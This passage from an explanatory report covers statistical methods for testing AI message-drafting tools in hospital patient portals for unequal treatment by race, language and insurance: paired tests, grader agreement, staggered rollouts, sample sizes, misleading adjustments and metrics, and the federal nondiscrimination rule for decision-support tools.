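Counting all the changes would probably not have revealed this. The drafts disagree in 12% of pairs, and repeated drafts for the same version might disagree almost as often. If the style lowered the chance of a visit offer by 3.2 percentage points for every message, the rate of disagreement would rise by only about 0.1 points, or half a pair in 500.

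The result is also close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that the choice between versions of McNemar's test matters. The exact test gives p = 0.052, and the mid-p test gives p = 0.040. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the exact test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against it because it is too cautious, which makes real differences harder to detect. In 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, its false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, although the threshold allowed 5%. They recommend the mid-p test, whose rate also stayed within 5%. Either choice is defensible if the hospital makes it before seeing the results.

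The 500 pairs must come from different messages. Running 50 messages ten times each would also produce 500 pairs, but pairs from the same message are not independent, and treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. For example, one part of the pain audit used six cases. With the case as the unit of analysis, that part could not have produced a p-value below 0.031, no matter how many times the models answered.

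Testing for differences in rare outcomes takes more messages. If advice to seek urgent care changes in only 2% of pairs, 500 messages will yield about ten changes, and even a split of eight to two would not be statistically significant. A small test may therefore be least able to check the most serious outcomes.

### Testing twenty outcomes

If the hospital tests 20 outcomes and the model treats both versions alike, the hospital should still expect one p-value below 0.05 by chance. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A p-value of 0.04 for visit offers is then weak evidence of a difference between the versions.

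The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 outcomes, each p-value must be below 0.0025. To meet this standard, the 60 disagreements would have to split 42 to 18, or the hospital would need about 1,070 pairs with the same proportions as before. Less strict methods control the expected share of findings that are false, but a p-value of 0.04 would pass the most common of these only if at least 16 of the 20 outcomes had similarly low p-values.

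The number of tests grows quickly when a hospital tries several cues, names and models. In the pain audit, 25 of the 1,386 comparisons had p-values below 0.05 before correction. None remained significant after correction across the whole audit, but six did when Young and Matthews corrected within smaller groups of comparisons. Testers should therefore also decide in advance which comparisons to correct together.

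A better plan is to name one or two main outcomes before the test, such as lost visit offers and omitted warnings, and treat the others as exploratory. If an exploratory outcome shows a difference, the hospital can retest it on new messages.

### Who grades the drafts

Running both versions of 500 messages five times produces 5,000 drafts. Generating them should be inexpensive. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for about 37,000 short answers from hosted models, although prompts with clinic notes would cost more. But a clinician who spent a minute on each draft would need 83 hours to score them all, so testers often use another language model as the grader.

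The choice of grader can determine the result. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used three small models to generate 29,256 answers to mental health questions. Three grading models judged whether the answers recommended managing the problem at home, a visit, or a medical resource such as a test or referral. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The graders averaged 0.118, below the common minimum of 0.60 for good agreement.

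| Graders compared | Home management: agreement (kappa) | Medical resource: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 31% (0.00) | 98% (0.00) |
| Llama and Qwen | 25% (0.00) | 96% (0.00) |
| OLMo and Qwen | 79% (0.48) | 96% (0.38) |

When an outcome is rare, two graders can agree on most drafts and still have a kappa near zero. If one grader finds referrals in two of 100 drafts and the other finds them in two different drafts, they agree on 96 drafts but disagree about every referral. A hospital that reports only percent agreement could easily miss that disagreement.

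The graders also gave opposite results for writing style. In the same set of answers, OLMo counted more visit recommendations when the question lacked detail, while Qwen counted fewer. Both differences were statistically significant, but differences by race and gender were not.

Liu and colleagues used small models that are now old, so newer graders may agree more often. But other graders have the problem too. A physician found errors in 57 of 100 Stanford drafts, while two versions of the checking software flagged only 43 and 36. Even a grader that misses errors equally often in both versions of a message can understate the difference between them. If it catches 60% of omitted warnings, a 10-point gap in omissions will look like 6 points.

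Liu and colleagues recommend using several grading models and publishing how well they agree. A hospital should also have clinicians score a random sample of the drafts and be wary of any difference that appears with only one grader.

Clinicians can then compare some of the drafts side by side, which may reveal differences they would miss when reading the drafts separately. Some pairs should be two drafts for an identical message. If clinicians see bias in 10% of those pairs, finding it in 12% of the pairs whose messages differ would mean little. Akhras and colleagues reran their prompts three times, but compared the wording and meaning of the repeats only with software.

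### What a clean result leaves untested

If the test finds no significant difference, that only limits how large the difference is likely to be. Had the 60 disagreements split evenly, the confidence interval would still have extended about 3 percentage points in each direction. For a hospital with 100,000 drafts a year, that could mean 3,000 more or fewer visit offers. Before testing, the hospital should decide the largest difference it would accept, and then use enough messages to rule out anything larger. It should repeat the test when it changes the model or the prompt.

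The test also holds constant some things that differ between real patients. Both versions of a message come with the same clinic note, so the test can't detect when one group's notes are older or less complete. The sample leaves out messages that never get a draft, such as those in Spanish under an English-only rule.

The test also leaves out the staff who handle the message. A greeting might not change the draft but still affect whether a nurse forwards the message to the doctor. Clinicians might add a missing warning to one patient's draft but not to another's. The differences in one-day replies that Rotenstein and colleagues found could persist even if every draft were equally good, because a draft doesn't reach the patient until someone opens the message and sends a reply.

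## Measuring the gap before and after drafting is introduced

A hospital has to track real messages, starting before the tool is introduced, to find out whether drafting changes who gets a prompt reply. Rotenstein and colleagues call for this kind of monitoring and think drafting could either narrow or widen disparities. Drafts in languages other than English might shorten some patients' wait, but the software might also translate poorly into those languages or respond differently to different groups.

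### One row for every thread

The basic record is a table with one row per message thread, including threads without a draft and threads that nobody answered.

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Sent | Time, clinic, intended clinician, language of the message, and whether the patient or a proxy wrote it |
| Draft made | Yes or no, the reason if not, and the version of the model and prompt |
| Draft used | Whether the responder started from the draft |
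| Amount edited | Share of the draft's words that the responder kept, and share of the final reply that came from the draft |
| Who replied | Role of the first responder, and whether the intended clinician ever replied |
| Time to reply | Hours to the first reply, with unanswered threads marked as unanswered |
| Follow-up needed | Another message, call or visit about the same problem within a week |

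Each row should also include the patient's race, insurance and preferred language. The table omits patients who never send messages, so the hospital should keep a count of all active patients in each group alongside the table.

Much of this is already in the electronic record. At Boston Medical Center, Tang and colleagues extracted the number of replies, the hours until the first reply, the role of the person who wrote it, and whether the patient sent the last message in the thread. A final message from the patient is an easy-to-collect sign of an unanswered follow-up question, although this measure also counts threads that end with the patient saying "thank you".

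Recording reply times in hours is more useful than recording only whether each reply met a deadline. Many institutions expect a reply within three business days, according to Rotenstein and colleagues, but a hospital that stored only whether it met that standard could not later tell which replies were sent within one day.

The column for proxies matters because caregivers more often manage the portal for patients who are not White, do not speak English or have public insurance, according to a review of messaging research by Guo and colleagues. A tool that skips proxy messages would therefore tend to draft replies to a smaller share of these groups' messages, even if its rules never mention race, language or insurance.

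Missing data can also distort the comparison. At Mass General Brigham, 73.2% of patients who had declined to state their race wrote to their primary care team in 2021, compared with 2.7% of those whose race was missing or unavailable. Perhaps portal users are more likely to see the question about race. A hospital that excluded both groups from the comparison would lose some of its most active writers along with people who rarely write.

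The hospital should also fix each patient's group at the start. Rotenstein and colleagues grouped patients by their insurance on January 1, 2021. If patients could change groups midway, a change in the Medicaid figures might only reflect a change in who had Medicaid.

### How coverage, use and effect combine

A draft can speed up a reply only if the software produces it and someone uses it. As a rough approximation, the gain for a group is:

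draft coverage × draft use × effect

The effect here is how much a used draft raises the chance of a reply within one business day, in percentage points. (Draft use is normally a share of replies. For simplicity, the calculation applies it to all threads with a draft.)

The table starts from the actual rates at Mass General Brigham. The 75% coverage and 20% use come from Stanford's pilot, and the effects are invented.

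| | English-preferring: gain | Reply within a day | Spanish-preferring: gain | Reply within a day | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | | 68.4% | | 58.0% | 10.4 |
| Half the coverage for Spanish | 75% × 20% × 10 = 1.5 | 69.9% | 37.5% × 20% × 10 = 0.75 | 58.75% | 11.15 |
| Equal coverage, twice the effect for Spanish | 75% × 20% × 10 = 1.5 | 69.9% | 75% × 20% × 20 = 3.0 | 61.0% | 8.9 |

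With half the coverage, Spanish-preferring patients get faster replies than before but fall further behind. The effect might double if a draft in Spanish saved staff from finding a translator, and the gap would then narrow by 1.5 points. But even an effect of 10 points is generous, because the published time savings are only seconds per message.

Low use also limits how much drafts can narrow the gap. Suppose every Spanish-preferring patient whose reply started from a draft got it within a day. If those messages were otherwise typical, drafts would raise their rate of replies within a day by 42 points, from 58% to 100%, and the whole group's rate would rise by 6.3 points. The gap would still be 5.6 points. A hospital with 20% use that hopes to close a gap this size needs to change something besides the drafts, or get staff to use them mainly for messages that would otherwise wait.

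The calculation also assumes that drafts don't affect the other messages in the pool, but they could if staff answer messages with drafts first because those look easier. Suppose this lowers the one-day rate by 2 points for messages without a draft. In the half-coverage example, 25% of English-preferring patients' messages have no draft, so that group loses 0.5 points and gains 1.0 overall. Among Spanish-preferring patients, 62.5% of messages have no draft, so that group loses 1.25 points and ends up 0.5 points worse off than before the tool was introduced. The gap grows to 11.9 points.

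### Subtracting changes that would have happened anyway

A before-and-after comparison of one group mixes the effect of drafting with everything else that changed. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change in another group:

(Spanish after − Spanish before) − (English after − English before)

In the half-coverage example, the subtraction gives 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75, so Spanish-preferring patients fell 0.75 points further behind. The subtraction cancels anything that affected both groups equally, such as a bad flu season, but not something that affected only one group. If the hospital hired Spanish-speaking nurses in the same year, their work would look like an effect of the software.

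Clinics without the tool can help with this, provided that they got new nurses too. These figures are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting clinics, English-preferring | 68.40% | 72.40% | +4.00 |
| Drafting clinics, Spanish-preferring | 58.00% | 63.25% | +5.25 |
| Comparison clinics, English-preferring | 67.00% | 69.50% | +2.50 |
| Comparison clinics, Spanish-preferring | 57.00% | 61.50% | +4.50 |

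In the drafting clinics, Spanish-preferring patients gained 1.25 points on English-preferring patients, and a manager there might well credit the drafts. But in the comparison clinics they gained 2 points without any drafts. The estimated effect of drafting on the difference between the groups is:

(5.25 − 4.00) − (4.50 − 2.50) = −0.75

Drafting slowed the improvement, even though the gap narrowed while it was in use.

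This estimate assumes that, without drafting, the gap would have changed by the same amount in both sets of clinics. Nobody can check this directly, but the months before the launch offer some evidence. If the gap was already narrowing faster in one set, the comparison is weak. The assumption is also doubtful if the drafting clinics volunteered or got the tool because they were well staffed.

### Introducing the tool in stages

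Few health systems will permanently withhold a tool from half of their clinics, but most can't introduce it everywhere at once, so they can compare clinics during a staggered rollout. A system with 12 clinics could start three every two months, drawing lots for the order so that the best-staffed clinics don't always go first. At each stage, the clinics still waiting serve as the comparison, and by the end every clinic has the tool. The UC San Diego trial did this on a small scale, with a three-week delay for some physicians.

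The analysis has to avoid using clinics that already have drafts as the comparison for later ones, because the effect in the earlier clinics may still be growing. Suppose drafts raise the one-day rate by 1 point in a clinic's first two months and by 3 points after that. A late clinic gains 1 point when it starts, while an early clinic passing its two-month mark gains 2 more. Subtracting the early clinic's gain from the late clinic's gives −1 point, which would look like harm even though drafting helped both clinics.

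If the same nurses answer messages for a clinic that gets drafting early and one that gets it late, time they save in the first may go to the second, and comparing the two would then understate the effect. It's therefore safer to randomize message pools than individual doctors.

### How many threads it takes

The adjusted gap between Black and White patients at Mass General Brigham was 1.1 points, at a base rate of about 68%. To detect a difference of that size, a simple comparison of two groups needs about this many threads in each:

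(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.011² ≈ 28,000

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning a study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

Detecting a 1.1-point change in a gap is harder than detecting a gap of that size within one period, because the calculation uses four rates instead of two, and each has its own random error. Detecting the change takes about 56,000 threads per group in each period, or roughly 225,000 altogether.

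The published pilots are much smaller. The Dutch study had 919 replies, UC San Diego's had 10,679 and Stanford's had 12,844. NYU's had just over 55,000 messages from all patients, which is about what the calculation requires for one group in one period.

Unequal group sizes make the shortage worse. Black patients sent about 4% of the threads at Mass General Brigham. In a pilot as large as Stanford's, that share would come to about 500 threads, and the pilot could easily miss a gap of less than 6 points between Black patients and everyone else. Spanish-preferring patients sent 11,903 threads to Mass General Brigham's primary care teams in a year. With a year of data before drafting and a year after, Mass General Brigham could reliably detect a change of about 1.8 points in the language gap. To detect the 0.75-point change in the half-coverage example, it would need nearly six years of data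 both before and after drafting.

All of these figures treat threads as independent, but threads from the same patient or to the same doctor resemble each other, so each one adds less information. The results from Mass General Brigham give a rough idea of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and White patients extended about 0.4 points either side of the raw estimate, and 0.9 points either side in the full model, which allowed for similarities between threads to the same physician. For Spanish-preferring patients, the margin grew from 0.8 to 1.6 points. When margins are twice as wide, a study needs about four times as many threads for the same precision, so the 56,000 threads would become more than 220,000 per group and period, although the model's other adjustments may account for some of the widening.

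A smaller hospital can still learn from differences in coverage and use, which can be far larger than the differences they produce in reply times. If coverage is 75% for one group and 37.5% for another, about two dozen threads from each are enough to detect the gap. Detecting a difference in draft use between 20% and 15% takes about 900 threads with drafts per group. A hospital could find out in its first week that Spanish-preferring patients seldom get drafts, and it has no reason to wait years for proof of slower replies before fixing the problem.

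Several health systems could pool their data on reply times. A single small pilot should report the confidence interval for each group, not just whether the difference was significant.

### Adjustments that remove part of the gap

A hospital can use a regression model to answer several questions about the same gap, and it can easily pick, without meaning to, the one that makes its tool look fair.

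| Factor held constant | Question that the model answers | What drops out of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Age and illness | Do similar patients get equally prompt replies? | Differences in medical need |
| Clinic | Does each clinic treat its own patients alike? | Unequal staff, money and software between clinics |
| Writing style | Do messages written in the same way fare equally? | Any penalty for the way a group tends to write |
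| Whether a draft existed | Do drafts help everyone who gets one? | Unequal draft coverage |

In the earlier invented example, most messages from English-preferring patients went to the faster of two clinics and most from Spanish-preferring patients went to the slower one, which produced overall one-day rates of 71% and 63%. Suppose that only the faster clinic gets drafts, and its rate rises from 75% to 80%. The overall rates become 75% and 65%, so the gap grows from 8 points to 10. A model that adjusts for the clinic would show no gap before or after, because each clinic still treats both groups alike. The whole increase comes from the decision about where to install the software, and adjusting for the clinic removes that increase from the estimate.

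Adjusting for writing style has a similar effect. At Mass General Brigham, style accounted for about 1.8 points of the 3.7-point gap between Black and White patients in replies from the intended clinician. If nurses or triage software forward long, detailed messages more readily, style is one of the ways the gap arises. Holding it constant would leave a gap of only about 1.9 points. That figure helps locate the cause, but on its own it would understate the disparity patients experience.

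The same thing happens on a dashboard that covers only messages with drafts. In the half-coverage example, this leaves out most messages from Spanish-preferring patients. Among the messages that remain, a draft adds an average of 2 points to the one-day rate in both languages (20% use × 10 points), so the tool appears to work equally well for both groups.

Past messaging, which Tang and colleagues adjusted for, is a less obvious case. Adjusting for it becomes riskier when the record covers several years, because patients who keep getting poor replies may stop writing. Comparing only patients who write equally often would then remove a consequence of the gap that the model is supposed to measure.

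Adjustment is still useful. If one group sends more messages late on Friday, a manager needs to know that before blaming the nurses for the gap. The Mass General Brigham study reports its results sensibly, giving the raw gap first and then adding each adjustment in turn, so readers can see how much of the gap the clinic explains.

### Measures that improve while the gap remains

Even with the right adjustments, a hospital can choose an outcome that automation equalizes between groups while care remains unequal. Reply time is the easiest such outcome to improve. Suppose staff answer 60 of every 100 messages from one group within a day, and all 60 replies settle the question. After drafting begins, they answer 70 within a day, but 20 of those replies only thank the patient and promise to look into it. The one-day reply rate has risen by 10 points, but the number of questions settled within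 a day has fallen from 60 to 50. Follow-up messages, calls and visits would reveal this, so the record needs to include them.

Warmth can hide a gap in a combined quality score. In the invented ratings below, out of 5, drafts give every reply the same friendly tone but leave the completeness of the advice unchanged:

| | Warmth, A / B | Completeness, A / B | Average, A / B | Gap in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
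| Before drafting | 3.8 / 3.2 | 4.0 / 3.2 | 3.90 / 3.20 | 0.70 |
| After drafting | 4.5 / 4.5 | 4.0 / 3.2 | 4.25 / 3.85 | 0.40 |

The gap in the average score falls by more than 40%, but group B's patients still get less complete advice. They may also be less likely to notice, because a curt reply gives a patient some reason to ask again. Patient satisfaction surveys could show the same misleading improvement.

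The amount of editing is also ambiguous. Guo and colleagues list edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final reply, among the common measures in studies of AI drafts. If staff edit group B's drafts less, the drafts may be better, or staff may be reading them less carefully. Someone has to read a sample of the replies to find out which.

Scoring drafts by their similarity to past replies can do more damage, because it treats past inequality as correct. Suppose clinicians warned about a side effect in 80% of replies to group A and 60% of replies to group B, although every patient needed the warning. A model that reproduced those replies exactly would get a perfect score for both groups and preserve the 20-point gap. A model that always included the warning would differ from 20% of past replies to group A and 40% of those to group B, so it would score lower than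 the first model, especially for group B, where it added the most missing warnings.

This mistake has a well-known precedent. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Its cost predictions were similarly accurate for Black and White patients, so comparing accuracy by race would have revealed little wrong.

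The software was biased because it used cost as a stand-in for need. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

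Past replies are similarly a stand-in for good replies. They can help estimate how much editing a draft will need, but judging whether the draft is good for the patient requires a separate standard, such as the list of necessary warnings that clinicians write for a test with paired messages.

### What the federal nondiscrimination rule requires

The federal regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) also prohibits hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210). Since May 2025, these hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

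Whether the HHS rule covers reply drafting depends on what the draft does. The definition covers any technology that a hospital uses "to support clinical decision-making", and it doesn't mention drafting. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that it includes even triage flowcharts, so software that labels messages as urgent almost certainly qualifies. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists diagnostic and treatment guidance tools among HHS's examples. Unlike a draft that confirms the clinic's opening hours, one that tells a patient to keep taking a blood pressure pill looks a lot like treatment guidance, even though a nurse approves it.

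If drafting is covered, the duty to identify and reduce risk would apply to many existing systems, because the prompt in Stanford's pilot included the patient's age. Preferred language may also count, since the regulation's definition of national origin includes a group's linguistic characteristics. Whether writing style counts is less clear, because an abrupt message doesn't measure race in any ordinary sense, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. Insurance and education are not on the list, so the rule does not directly address the slower replies to Medicaid patients at Mass General Brigham.

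Like the translation rule, section 92.210 appears to have remained in force in late 2026. HHS said in June that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, color, national origin, age and disability.

Disparate-impact liability under Title VI ended in July 2026, which makes it harder to judge how much force the rule has in practice. LeadingAge points out that the change is limited to Title VI. But the Section 1557 regulations require hospitals to comply with the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations, and those no longer include a ban on practices with discriminatory effects. A complaint that a drafting tool only produces unequal results by race is therefore probably weaker than it was, even under Section 1557. The rule's text still requires reasonable efforts to reduce risk.

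HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination, so a hospital's record of its gaps could be used against it. Avoiding that record would still be a poor choice if the tool falls under 92.210, because a hospital would have difficulty showing reasonable efforts to reduce a risk it never measured. A hospital that finds a gap and fixes its cause can also better answer an accusation of intentional discrimination than one that never looked.

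Remedies also differ in legal risk. According to LeadingAge, the Title VI provisions that HHS removed included one that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. Sending messages to doctors because the patients are Black would now be legally risky. Turning on Spanish drafts, adding staff to slow clinics or setting clear criteria for forwarding messages should be easier to defend, because each changes the process for everyone.

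### Whether any deployment reports results by group

Section 92.210 does not require a hospital to publish what it finds, and no one seems to have published results from a live deployment of AI drafting broken down by the patient's race or preferred language. The pilots report averages for all patients, or by specialty and staff role. Guo and colleagues' review, which covers studies up to September 2025, leaves the effects on equity to future research.

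Such checks are also uncommon for other clinical software. Okwei cites a review in which only five of 84 studies of decision-support tools for surgery reported any analysis of equity. Some hospitals may have done this work internally, since the data are mostly in systems they already own. Until one publishes coverage, use and reply times for each group, outsiders can't tell which row of the coverage table is closest to what is happening.
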